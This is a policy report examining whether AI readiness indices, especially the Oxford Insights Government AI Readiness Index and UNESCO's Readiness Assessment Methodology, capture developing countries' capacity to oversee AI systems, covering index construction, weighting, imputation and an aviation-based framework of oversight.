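# Measuring government AI oversight capacity in developing countries through readiness indices

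## What readiness indices are and what oversight capacity means

An AI readiness index is a score or ranking of how prepared countries or governments are to use, govern or adapt to artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, consultancies, media companies and international bodies publish these indices, usually every year. Puerta Pereira compared nine of them in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. The nine measure between 12 and 122 items each, and seven give each country one overall score. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which scores 195 countries (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, instead uses a questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which leads to a national report without a rank.

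Most people encounter an index as a single number in the news. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the Philippines ranked 49th of 195, with 57.76 points out of 100. Oxford Insights corrected its figures a month later, and the country moved up to 43rd. Some governments use such rankings to set targets. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) notes that Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy aims to place the country among the world's top 15 in AI.

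Oversight capacity is the ability of a country's regulators to examine an AI system and act on what they find. A minister or aid donor who sees a country's readiness score may have this narrower question in mind. For example, they may want to know whether regulators could oversee a system that a foreign company sells to the country's banks to decide who gets a loan. Whether the score indicates this capacity depends on how its makers built it and on what oversight consists of.

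In this report, developing countries are those below the World Bank's high-income threshold. The Bank places every economy in one of four groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) based on the previous year's gross national income per person, according to its *Understanding country income*. The grouping affects which countries can receive development aid and cheap loans. Jordan entered the upper-middle group in 2026 with US$5,260 per person, above the group's floor of US$4,636, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status*. Levy Yeyati's country lists count both Malawi and China as developing, so an average for developing countries combines states with very different resources.

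### How a composite index is made

Most readiness indices are composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country has published an AI strategy. The makers of an index put the indicators on a common scale and average them using weights they choose. They usually sort the indicators into groups, often called pillars, and score each pillar before combining them. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

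Building an index starts with defining what to measure and choosing indicators. The OECD advises starting from what one would like to measure rather than from the data available. But data are scarce, so builders often use proxies. In the OECD's example, the number of employees who have access to a computer stands in for the number who use one.

Few countries report all the data, so the builder next either drops the incomplete cases or estimates the missing values. Estimating them is called imputation, and one simple method is to use the average value from the countries that did report.

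The indicators then need a common scale, since nobody can average a percentage with a headcount. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* recommends choosing a method that suits the data and gives min-max rescaling as a common one. For a country with value x on some indicator, where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the sample,

score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min).

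The lowest-scoring country gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the rest fall in between. Finally, the builder weights the scores and averages them. Most composite indices use equal weights. The OECD considers weights to be value judgements whatever method produces them, and says equal weights can hide the lack of any empirical basis for the choice.

In a hypothetical example, Country A has published an AI strategy but employs nobody who can test an AI system. Country B has only a draft strategy, but its regulators employ twelve people who can.

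| Indicator | Range in the sample | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy (0 = none, 1 = draft, 2 = published) | 0 to 2 | 2, score 100 | 1, score 50 |
| Government services available online | 10% to 90% | 58%, score 60 | 58%, score 60 |
| Regulatory staff able to test AI systems | 0 to 40 | 0, score 0 | 12, score 30 |
| Overall score (simple average) | | 53.3 | 46.7 |

Country A ranks higher because its published strategy makes up for its empty testing office. Statisticians call this compensability. Under linear averaging, a surplus on one indicator offsets a deficit on another at a constant rate. Other defensible choices reverse the order. If the builder gives staff half of the weight and each of the other indicators a quarter, Country A falls to 40 and Country B leads with 42.5. If the builder multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root (a geometric mean, which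 penalises low values more heavily), Country A scores 0 and Country B scores 44.8.

Imputation can do more damage than weighting. The OECD quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous". Suppose Country A never reports its staff numbers, and the builder fills the gap with the sample average of 20. Country A now scores 50 on staff and 70 overall, so it has gained almost 17 points by not reporting the number. A government without testers may well be less likely to report how many it has, and the usual imputation methods do not account for that.

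Min-max scores are also relative. If the best-staffed country had 400 testers instead of 40, Country B's twelve would earn 3 points instead of 30, though nothing in Country B had changed. A country can also score 100 without having enough testers, because it only needs to have the most in the sample. In a large index, any one indicator also has little effect on the total. If an index has six equally weighted pillars and staffing is one of twelve equally weighted indicators in its pillar, staffing makes up one seventy-second of the total. A country that went from no testers to the largest team in the world would gain 1.4 points overall.

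Composite indices are still useful because they condense a great deal of information and draw political attention to subjects that would otherwise get little. The OECD asks those who build them to publish their choices, recalculate the results under different weights and methods, and let readers break the score down into its indicators. This last step matters most for questions about oversight, because the overall score doesn't show which indicators produced it.

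### Adopting, adapting and overseeing

The word "readiness" covers at least three abilities. Levy Yeyati distinguishes two of them, calling the capacity to adopt AI "readiness" and the capacity to adapt to its effects "preparedness". Adoption requires data, computing power, connectivity and people with AI skills, while adaptation requires retraining, support for displaced workers and institutions that can change course. A country with fast networks and capable civil servants may still have rigid labour markets and weak social protection, which would make it ready but unprepared in his terms.

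Oversight is a separate ability from adopting AI or adapting to it. Levy Yeyati's scheme places regulation and enforcement under adaptation, but oversight and adaptation need different people and different budgets. A labour ministry can adapt to AI by retraining call-centre workers without anyone on its staff having examined a model. A government can also adopt AI without overseeing it, by putting chatbots in every ministry and relying on the vendor's word that they work. Conversely, a country that uses little AI might have a small, competent team in its central bank that checks the credit models of foreign lenders.

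Published indices combine these abilities in different proportions. Puerta Pereira sorts the nine indices into those that cover development and adoption, those that cover governance and responsibility, and those that cover both. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index averages scores for digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics. The Oxford Insights index has separate pillars for public sector adoption, governance and resilience (which includes managing the social and economic effects of AI), and all three count towards one score. A rise in such a score might come from better online services, a new retraining programme or a stronger regulator.

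### The five parts of oversight capacity

Civil aviation has a detailed account of what a state needs to oversee a technology. In *Doc 9734 part A*, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines safety oversight as the state's function of ensuring that people and organisations in aviation comply with national safety law. The document lists eight critical elements, including legislation, qualified technical personnel, technical tools and the resolution of safety issues. It also lists licensing and surveillance, the routine work that the other elements make possible. Adapted to AI, the list has five parts.

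Oversight capacity first requires legal powers, meaning a law that lets a named body demand information, test an AI system, order changes and stop its use. The statute and the rules made under it are the basic evidence of these powers. A case in which the regulator used a power and a court upheld it is better evidence.

Technical regulatory staff are public employees in a regulator or similar body who can test or audit AI systems, or judge technical evidence about them. Useful evidence of this capacity would include the number of filled posts, the staff's qualifications, how long they stay and which systems they have examined. An organisation chart is poor evidence because some of the posts on it may be empty. In aviation, ICAO's standards require states to set minimum qualifications for inspectors and keep training records. ICAO also recommends that states offer pay and conditions good enough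 to keep inspectors, and have a method for working out how many they need.

Oversight also requires access to systems and information. Under ICAO's rules, a country's aviation law must give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, personnel and records. Similarly, an AI regulator needs to be able to test a system and see its documentation and records of its failures. A log of the regulator's requests, the developer's answers and the time each answer took would show whether the regulator has this access in practice. Access is likely to be hardest to get for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private laboratories do much of the frontier work, and Oxford Insights expects a clearer split between a handful of "model makers" and the "model takers" that must manage the effects. A regulator in a model-taking country may have to request access from a company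 that has no office there.

Technical means are the computing power, software tools and test data a regulator needs to examine an AI system. Model evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It also requires test questions in the languages the country's citizens speak. Budgets and computing contracts are some evidence that a regulator has these means, but a report on a test it ran itself, detailed enough for someone else to repeat, is much stronger evidence.

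Follow-through means acting on a finding. ICAO requires a documented process for resolving safety issues, with a record of progress and enforcement where necessary. For AI, evidence of follow-through would be orders, fines, withdrawn or repaired systems, and a second test to confirm the repair.

These five parts depend on each other, so the weakest one limits oversight capacity, and an average cannot show this. A regulator with forty engineers but no right of access can examine only what a developer chooses to show it, and one with every legal power but no engineers, its own or borrowed, has to take the developer's explanations on trust. This is a reason to report the five parts separately, or at least to combine them in a way that does not let strong laws make up for missing staff.

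The aviation comparison has limits. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) that aviation oversight relies on systems that engineers can fully specify and trace from cause to effect. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training, varies with context and may change after release. He concludes that supervisors need continuous monitoring and interpretation more than one-off certification. If he is right, AI oversight needs the same five parts but depends more on staff and access, because a certificate goes out of date sooner.

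### On paper and in practice

Each of the five parts can exist in laws and strategies without existing in what institutions do. Janssen, who is responsible for AI supervision at the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, writes in *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel* that legislation, "however powerful on paper", is only as effective as its enforcement. The consultancy Public First similarly observes that government AI strategies do not produce results by themselves.

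Aviation gives an idea of how far oversight in practice can lag behind legislation. ICAO's auditors put several hundred standard questions to each state and calculate the percentage with a satisfactory answer. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives global averages for 2024 of 78.3% for primary legislation, 63.2% for qualified technical personnel and 57.1% for the resolution of safety issues. In West and Central Africa, the averages were 82.6% for legislation and 35.7% for resolution. Ten years earlier they were 67.9% and 28.5%, so the legislation score rose about twice as much as the resolution score. Anyone judging the region's aviation authorities by their laws alone would have rated them well above what the auditors found. Aviation is an older field with binding international standards, so AI regulators may turn out differently.

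Indices focus on laws and other documents partly because these are easier to check than practice. ICAO can confirm a new law or procedure from its headquarters, but it sends a team to check much of the rest. Researchers who compile an AI index covering well over a hundred countries rely mostly on desk research. One of the twelve items in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's AI and Democratic Values Index is whether a country has an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight. A "yes" earns one point, "partly" half a point and "no" nothing. The item is relevant and easy to verify, but an agency with two lawyers can earn the same point as one with fifty engineers.

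Whether such an item is good enough depends on its construct validity, the extent to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The OECD states the principle as "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Validity also depends on how the score is used. Oxford Insights set out to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and its index could do that well but still be a poor guide to whether a regulator can test a model. Using it for the second purpose requires separate evidence that countries with high scores have regulators that have examined AI systems and acted on the results. The pattern should also hold among countries of similar income, since otherwise the score may reflect little more than wealth.

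## The case for scoring every government: the Oxford Insights index

The main argument for the Oxford Insights index is its coverage. The 2025 edition scores 195 countries on one scale, so a development bank that wants to support AI policy can compare every government it might help. For example, 18 countries, including Bolivia, Madagascar and Niger, scored zero for Policy Capacity, the pillar that covers a government's AI policy, the resources behind it and its international cooperation. The bank could reasonably start by asking these governments what they need, since the scores don't show that.

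Oxford Insights also intends the index to guide policymakers. In *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, Miller and Stirling (2019) wrote that they did not want to "create or fuel a global race for AI", but to help policymakers see where they were doing well and where to direct their attention. The pillar scores are more useful for this than the rank. Uganda's rank of 113th in the 2025 edition does little to show its ministers where to focus. Its scores of 70.84 for Public Sector Adoption and 12.00 for Policy Capacity suggest that the government's digital services are well ahead of its AI policy.

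Many governments treat the index as a benchmark, and Iida and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 edition, say that UNESCO and the G20 also use it. When the edition came out in December 2025, Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced a 16-place rise, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally* (2025). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reported that the Saudi state news agency publicised the kingdom's first place in its region. Egypt's communications minister attributed a 14-place rise to his government's AI policy in Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. These announcements show that governments value a good rank, but they are weaker evidence that the index changes what governments do, because a ministry can publicise a rise whatever caused it.

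Wide coverage also limits what the index can measure. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) say in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* that they aim to include as many countries as possible and choose indicators with data for most of them. An indicator that only a few dozen governments report would not qualify, however relevant it was to oversight. The OECD advises against starting from the available data.

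### From public services to public benefit

Oxford Insights first published the index in 2017, for OECD members. In 2019, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre, it extended the ranking to 194 governments and scored them on 11 measures. *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) used 33 indicators, grouped into 10 dimensions. By 2023 the index had 39 indicators in three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. The 2024 edition kept those pillars and scored 188 countries on 40 indicators, as the Tashkent Times reported.

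Throughout these years, Oxford Insights asked much the same question, which was how ready a government was to use AI to deliver public services, and it chose indicators to match. A health ministry that wants to use AI needs companies that can supply it, data about its patients and officials who can run a digital project. It has less need of a regulator that can examine the AI systems banks use to decide on loans, so such a regulator was marginal to the question.

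The 2025 edition has a new question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Iida and colleagues give three reasons for the change, including that public services are only one way AI can benefit people, and a government can also buy AI, develop it or promote its use in the wider economy. They also say the new question is closer to what governments want from the index, which is advice on how to respond to AI as a whole.

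The remaining reason concerns oversight most directly. Iida and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more capable and widely used, it creates larger and more severe problems, so governments have to reduce the harm to individuals and society and manage the move to an economy that uses AI. An index about public benefit has to include this work, which an index about public services could leave out, though oversight is only one part of the new question.

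Oxford Insights expanded the index to 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars to answer the broader question. The expanded edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, though the company usually publishes in December and has invited governments to send evidence for a 2026 edition.

The new method makes it hard to compare the 2025 ranks with earlier ones. China rose from 23rd to 8th in one year and Spain from 31st to 13th. Neither government is likely to have changed that much in twelve months, so much of the movement probably comes from the new indicators and weights. The same problem affects Egypt's longer climb, from 111th in 2019 to 65th in 2024 and 51st in the December 2025 release, because Oxford Insights used 11 measures for the first rank, 40 for the second and 69 for the third. Egypt did adopt and then update a national AI strategy during this period, so part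 of the rise may be real. Measuring how much would require scoring Egypt by the same method in all three years. Even when the method stayed stable, Hankins and colleagues cautioned that they could not always trace a change in a score to a particular policy.

### The theory of change and the six pillars

The 2025 framework starts from a theory of change, an account of how actions should lead to a result. A government first uses its policy capacity to decide its role in AI. It then has two main levers: governance, which protects the public interest, and infrastructure, which secures the computing power and data that AI needs. With these in place, the government can support the use of AI in the public sector and its spread through the economy. It also has to build resilience, so that society can absorb the effects and the benefits reach people widely.

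In this theory, safeguards are mainly a means to beneficial use. This is a reasonable view, since people are more likely to use AI in a hospital if they trust that somebody has checked it. But it also means the framework has no separate pillar for checking.

Three of the six pillars have little to do with oversight. AI Infrastructure covers computing capacity, the technical systems around it and access to good data. Public Sector Adoption covers whether the government tries out AI on its own problems, expands what works and delivers services online. Development and Diffusion covers the maturity of the country's AI industry, the supply of skilled people, AI research and the use of AI by local businesses. A regulator could use some of these resources, particularly the skilled people, but the pillars don't measure whether regulators have access to them.

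Policy Capacity measures whether the government can design and carry out AI policies that follow a clear national vision. It also covers the resources assigned to that vision and the government's part in international cooperation. Ethiopia, for instance, has set aside 1.13 billion birr (about US$7.7 million) for AI, while Iida and colleagues note that many other countries have a strategy but no dedicated funding. Policy Capacity is a background condition for oversight. A government with no AI policy and no budget for one is unlikely to have hired AI inspectors, but a government with both may have spent the money on data centres instead.

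Governance is the closest of the six to legal powers. It measures whether the government has clear principles for developing and adopting AI while protecting people's rights. Under the definition, the government should also apply these principles in its own practices and structures, support their wider use, and maintain what Iida and colleagues call an adaptive environment for regulatory compliance. The definition includes compliance but not inspection or enforcement, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a regulator has ever examined an AI system.

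The Resilience pillar covers managing the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI use, as well as monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security. Only monitoring risks requires people who understand what advanced models can do, but both kinds of work count toward the same pillar score.

### What lies behind the pillar scores

The 2025 report describes its pillars but does not list the 69 indicators, their sources or how researchers coded them. It refers readers to a dataset on the company's website. Its printed scores and regional chapters give some idea of what the three pillars contain.

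Researchers appear to have graded countries' Policy Capacity on a small number of items with a few levels each. Of the 195 scores, 192 are whole or half numbers, and 4.00, 11.50, 15.50 and 23.00 each appear many times. Averaging survey results or economic statistics would almost never produce this pattern, but a researcher who read each government's documents and recorded whether a strategy was absent, in preparation or published would likely produce it.

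For Governance, the chapter on sub-Saharan Africa reports that 14 countries are developing AI ethics principles and that only Namibia has published guidelines. For Resilience, it reports that 13 countries have committed in their strategies to monitoring AI risks, and that four of these strategies include a detailed method for assessing them. These counts probably come from coded indicators. If so, the index usefully distinguishes a general promise to monitor risks from a detailed method, though both are still things a government writes in a strategy.

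The Resilience pillar probably also includes a country's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models or researches their safety. According to the chapter on the Pacific, the region places fifth in Resilience because Australia and New Zealand have both joined the network and set up their own institutes.

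The 2023 edition did include a full list of indicators, which shows how Oxford Insights had earlier turned such ideas into data. The table below gives the twelve in its Government pillar. The last column shows the most points each could add to a country's total out of 100, calculated from the published method.

| Dimension | Indicator | Source | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | National AI strategy (yes or no) | Desk research | 8.3 |
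| Governance and Ethics | Data protection and privacy legislation | United Nations | 1.7 |
| Governance and Ethics | Cybersecurity | Global Cybersecurity Index | 1.7 |
| Governance and Ethics | Regulatory quality | Worldwide Governance Indicators | 1.7 |
| Governance and Ethics | National ethics framework (yes or no) | Desk research | 1.7 |
| Governance and Ethics | Accountability | Worldwide Governance Indicators | 1.7 |
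| Digital Capacity | Online services | UN e-Government Survey | 2.8 |
| Digital Capacity | Foundational IT infrastructure | World Bank GovTech Maturity Index | 2.8 |
| Digital Capacity | Promotion of investment in emerging technologies | Network Readiness Index | 2.8 |
| Adaptability | Government effectiveness | Worldwide Governance Indicators | 2.8 |
| Adaptability | Responsiveness to change | Global Competitiveness Index | 2.8 |
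| Adaptability | Procurement data | Global Data Barometer | 2.8 |

Hankins and colleagues averaged the indicators within each dimension, then the dimensions within each pillar, then the three pillars. They describe all three levels as equally weighted, but an indicator counts for more when its dimension has fewer indicators. The Vision dimension had only one, so whether a country had an AI strategy determined a quarter of its Government pillar score and a twelfth of its total. A strategy counted five times as much as data protection law. In 2023 Rwanda became the first low-income country to publish an AI strategy, and it ranked 84th with 45.39 points. Without the strategy, all else equal, it would have scored 37.06 and ranked 113th.

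Only two of the twelve indicators concern AI specifically, and neither concerns a regulator. The indicator for regulatory quality records perceptions of how well a government makes policies and regulations that promote private business, not whether its officials can examine a technical product. Another indicator, in the Technology Sector pillar, is the share of time that senior managers spend dealing with government regulations, and countries score higher when managers spend less. A country that strengthened oversight by requiring thorough testing of AI systems could therefore score slightly lower, though the indicator is worth at most 2.2 points.

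Some of the scores also rested on estimates. Where a country had no data for an indicator, Hankins and colleagues usually used the average for countries in the same region and income group. This is more careful than using a worldwide average, but an estimated value cannot show that a country has done better or worse than its peers. Hankins and colleagues identified 26 countries with more than 40% estimated data, including Somalia, South Sudan and Vanuatu. Some of the real data were old, with cybersecurity figures dating from 2020 and figures for responsiveness to change from 2019.

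In 2024, Oxford Insights left out any country with data for less than half of the indicators. According to *Data Critique*, a University of California, Los Angeles review of that year's dataset, this rule excluded seven countries: Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, North Korea, Palau and Tuvalu. The 2025 edition scores all seven. This wider coverage may be an advantage of having researchers read government documents, which they can do even for countries that statistical agencies overlook. It could also mean that the new edition tolerates more missing data, in which case the wider coverage is worth less.

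### How the weights work: India's score

In 2023 anyone could check a country's total by averaging its three pillar scores. India's were 75.18, 49.39 and 63.17, which average to its published total of 62.58. In 2025 India's six pillar scores averaged 69.45, but its published total was 66.55, so the pillars cannot have had equal weights.

The 2025 report does not print the weights. They are nevertheless possible to work out, because the report gives all the pillar scores and, in its regional chapters, the totals of a number of countries. Each total is a weighted sum of six known numbers, and a handful of countries is enough to identify the six weights. The following set reproduces India's score:

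| Pillar | India's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 96.00 | 10% | 9.60 |
| Governance | 64.03 | 15% | 9.60 |
| AI Infrastructure | 63.31 | 25% | 15.83 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 79.07 | 15% | 11.86 |
| Development and Diffusion | 54.85 | 25% | 13.71 |
| Resilience | 59.46 | 10% | 5.95 |
| Total | | 100% | 66.55 |

The same weights reproduce the totals of 13 other countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Fiji, Kazakhstan and the United States, to within 0.01 points. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, where the weights give 75.73 and 62.70 but the regional chapter prints 73.11 and 61.23. The printed totals are probably left over from the uncorrected December version, because the corrected ranking matches the calculated scores for both countries. It places Australia ninth, which fits a score of 75.73, while 73.11 would put it thirteenth. New Zealand's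 rank of 37th also fits its calculated score. The weights are inferred, but with this many matches they are very unlikely to be wrong.

India's total is lower than its simple average because its best pillar, Policy Capacity, has a weight of only 10%. India scores 96.00 on that pillar but only 54.85 for Development and Diffusion, which has a weight of 25%. A ten-point improvement in Governance would add 1.5 points to the total, while the same improvement in AI Infrastructure would add 2.5.

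These weights address one possible complaint about the earlier editions. In 2023, an AI strategy alone could earn a country 8.3 points. In 2025, all of Policy Capacity, which also covers resources and international cooperation, is worth 10. The index also now gives more weight to a government's own work relative to its country's resources. The Government pillar made up a third of the 2023 score, while Policy Capacity, Governance, Public Sector Adoption and Resilience together make up half of the 2025 score. This is an improvement for an index that is supposed to measure governments.

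The other half still comes from infrastructure, industry, research and skills. That is defensible for the question Oxford Insights set, since a government cannot harness AI in a country that has no computing power and nobody who knows how to use it. It is less suitable for judging oversight, because the three pillars closest to oversight carry 35% of the total, and this share includes industrial strategy and labour policy. A country can also make up for a very low score in any of these pillars with higher scores elsewhere. If India had scored zero for Resilience, its total would have been 60.61, and it would still have ranked 41st of 195.

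A reader interested in oversight should therefore look at the Governance and Resilience scores separately instead of the total. Oxford Insights publishes all six pillar scores for every country.

### The makers' own caveats

Cruz reported China in sixth place in the Oxford Insights index in December 2025, and the corrected edition puts it eighth. Oxford Insights warns that the index probably underrates China. Iida and colleagues explain that the Chinese government discloses little about its initiatives, that outsiders have limited access to data on where AI is used, and that Chinese technology operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards.

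China's pillar scores fit this explanation. It scores above 74 in five pillars but only 49.02 in Public Sector Adoption, below the world average of about 54. This is the pillar where researchers most need to know what is happening inside a government. Under the index's weights, if China matched Singapore's 92.50 in this pillar, its total would rise from 76.27 to 82.79 and it would overtake France for second place.

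Miller and Stirling ranked China 20th in 2019, which they called surprising because its central and local governments were already using AI in public services. They attributed the result largely to missing data. In the same edition, Isaac Rutenberg, who directs a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, wrote that common measures of innovation, such as patent applications, suit African economies poorly and that much of the information about AI on the continent was anecdotal. He expected better data to improve African ranks over time. The number of African countries in the top 100 rose from 12 in 2019 to 16 in 2025, but the index's method also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from better data.

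Missing information is probably a bigger problem for small countries than for China. Anyone who follows AI knows that China's position looks too low and can allow for it. Few people outside Malawi or Laos would notice if the score missed a regulator there that had quietly tested a bank's credit model. Oxford Insights tries to reduce the problem by inviting governments to submit evidence. This should help, but a ministry with an office for international rankings will find it easier to respond than one with three overworked officials.

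A second caveat is that the framework is normative. Its pillars set out what Iida and colleagues think a government should consider to be ready for AI, but a government may reasonably have other priorities. A low score can therefore reflect a choice as well as a lack of capacity. For example, a small island state that spends its limited budget on storm protection will score poorly on AI Infrastructure, even if that is the right decision for its citizens.

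Iida and colleagues also accept that there are several paths to readiness. Some governments regulate AI by law, and others use what they call soft law, such as guidelines and voluntary codes. South Korea's AI law allows heavy fines for companies that break it, while Japan relies more on guidance from a central coordinating body. The index measures both approaches without treating either as the correct one. Iida and colleagues add that measuring such different paths is complex and that they planned to refine their method in 2026.

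This neutrality is sensible in a ranking of 195 political systems, because a single legal model would penalise countries for having different institutions. However, the choice between law and guidance affects oversight, because a regulator that relies on a voluntary code can only ask a company for its test results. If a country with a binding law and one with a voluntary code earn similar marks for governance principles, their scores will not show which could examine a system whose maker refused to cooperate.

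## The case for assessing without ranking: UNESCO's methodology

A written report can describe legal differences that a score doesn't show. UNESCO chose written reports for its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which grew out of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of principles and policy actions that 193 member states adopted. *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which contains the questionnaire, quotes paragraph 49 of the Recommendation as its mandate. That paragraph recognises that countries differ in how ready they are to carry out the Recommendation, and calls readiness "a dynamic status". It also commits UNESCO to developing a method that helps "interested Member States" assess their readiness at a given moment.

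The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a service for governments that want it. UNESCO says the aim is to encourage dialogue, share good practice and get governments to collect missing data, not to rank countries. It also uses the findings to decide what help to offer each country, and a rank is of little use for this.

A public ranking would probably also make countries more resistant to being assessed. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that carried out Chile's assessment, observed that countries may resist an assessment when they expect to score badly on some indicators. UNESCO still allows countries to be compared on specific topics, so that they can learn from each other.

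In a November 2025 submission to a United Nations commission, UNESCO (2025) said it was using the RAM in over 70 countries, including some with unfinished assessments, up from about 50 two years earlier. More have followed, including Kazakhstan, which started its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). UNESCO also told the commission that one of its projects includes "refining the methodology", but as of early December 2026 the 2023 questionnaire still appears to be the current version.

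### From questionnaire to roadmap

UNESCO first selects a country, often at the government's request, and secures support from senior politicians so that government agencies will cooperate. It then sets up a national stakeholder team with members from ministries, universities, civil society, companies and UNESCO. One member comes from the ministry responsible for AI or digital policy.

An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support. In India, the law firm Ikigai Law conducted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. In Ukraine, a consulting group launched the assessment with UNESCO, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

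The consultant and the team then complete the questionnaire. UNESCO can fill in many of the statistics beforehand from international datasets. Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to discuss missing answers and, if necessary, ask senior officials to help obtain the data. At a final workshop, a wider group comments on the draft report. UNESCO publishes the finished report with a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. The government can later ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment.

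The consultant's independence may vary between countries. The main text of UNESCO's methodology has the consultant carry out the assessment with the national team's support. In the annex, the national team leads, and a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the team and combine its members' work. If funds are short, one consultant may cover several countries.

### The five dimensions

The questionnaire opens with five general questions, including which ministries are responsible for AI and what makes AI policy difficult to develop. The remaining questions cover five dimensions. Some need a numerical answer, and others need a written answer with links to documents.

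The legal dimension covers AI strategy and regulation, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety and public sector capacity. The social and cultural dimension includes the gender gap in internet use and whether data exist for training AI systems in indigenous languages. The scientific and educational dimension covers research spending, publications, patents and AI courses. The economic dimension covers investment, high-tech exports and the demand for AI skills. The technical and infrastructural dimension covers internet access, electricity, data centres and the quality of official statistics.

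Most of UNESCO's methodology concerns the conditions for developing and using AI. Nearly all the questions relevant to oversight are in the legal dimension or among the general questions.

### The ability to assess AI systems

UNESCO's definition of the capacity it wants countries to build includes "the ability to assess AI systems in line with the Recommendation", suitable human capital, infrastructure, policies and regulations. This is closer to oversight capacity than Oxford Insights' aim of measuring how far a government can harness AI. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported in 2023 that UNESCO's tool "gauges the technical capacities of public servants and institutions", but the tool's questions cover much less than this.

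The natural place to look for these capacities is the "public sector capacity" category (2.2.8). Its one main question is whether the government has a strategy or programme to improve digital skills in the public sector. The two follow-up questions are whether a digital skills programme exists and whether it is mandatory for new public employees. UNESCO took this item from the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index.

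A government could answer yes to all three questions by requiring every new clerk to take a course on spreadsheets and email security, while another might have to answer no to all three even though its central bank employs twelve people who can test credit models.

The questionnaire counts technical experts, but not those in regulators. It covers the number of AI researchers in universities and public research organisations, the share of employees who work as data scientists, and the number per capita of grandmasters, the top rank on the data science competition website Kaggle. The table below compares the five parts of oversight capacity with the closest questions in the RAM.

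| Part of oversight capacity | Closest questions | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Has the country enacted binding AI regulation (2.2.1.2)? Does it have a law or policy on monitoring and redress for harms from AI (2.2.6.2)? | Whether a regulator has used its powers |
| Technical regulatory staff | What is the composition of the teams responsible for AI governance (1.4)? Is there a digital skills programme (2.2.8)? | How many people can test an AI system or judge technical evidence |
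| Access | Can regulators or courts request information about AI systems (2.2.6.2.2)? | Whether they have done so, and what they received |
| Technical means | How many data centres does the country have per capita (6.2.3.1)? | Whether regulators have computing power, software or test data |
| Follow-through | Does the data protection law include enforcement mechanisms and compensation (2.2.2.2.8)? | Orders, fines and repaired systems |

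Question 1.4 is the most promising one for learning about staff. After asking which ministries are responsible for AI governance, UNESCO asks respondents to "elaborate on the composition of the teams." It does not specify what it means by composition, so a thorough respondent could list everyone's profession and experience, but another could just as reasonably list the departments involved or the balance of men and women. Because the question refers to ministries, the answer may also leave out a central bank or data protection authority that supervises AI.

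Question 2.2.6.2.2 is whether regulators or courts can request information about AI systems "and their inner workings". This is more specific than any of the twelve indicators in Oxford Insights' 2023 Government pillar.

However, the question is poorly placed in the questionnaire because it follows up on one about laws on harm from AI. In a country with no such law, the team may skip it, even if banking law already lets the central bank demand the same information from lenders. This seems to have happened in Chile. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) states that Chile had no law on oversight or compensation for damage caused by AI, and does not discuss what the country's existing regulators could request.

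In its guidance, UNESCO partly makes up for these gaps by encouraging teams to go beyond the questions and add any detail that would help explain a country's strengths or problems. A team could therefore write several pages about regulators' technical staff, but whether it does depends on who is on the team and what they think is important.

### What a written answer can record

The strongest argument for the RAM is that UNESCO asks both whether laws exist and how well they work. The questionnaire includes 23 follow-up questions about whether anyone has assessed the effectiveness of a law, policy or strategy, and 11 of these are in the legal dimension.

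Chile's data protection law shows why assessing without ranking helps. Chile has had one since 1999, so it would get full marks on an indicator that recorded only whether a law existed. UNESCO's report on Chile instead draws on earlier evaluations to list eight shortcomings, including an unclear scope and too many exceptions for sensitive data. Another is weak enforcement, which the report attributes to ineffective procedures, insufficient penalties and an inadequate authority. No single body enforced the law across the country. A minister seeking to improve data protection could use this list to draft amendments.

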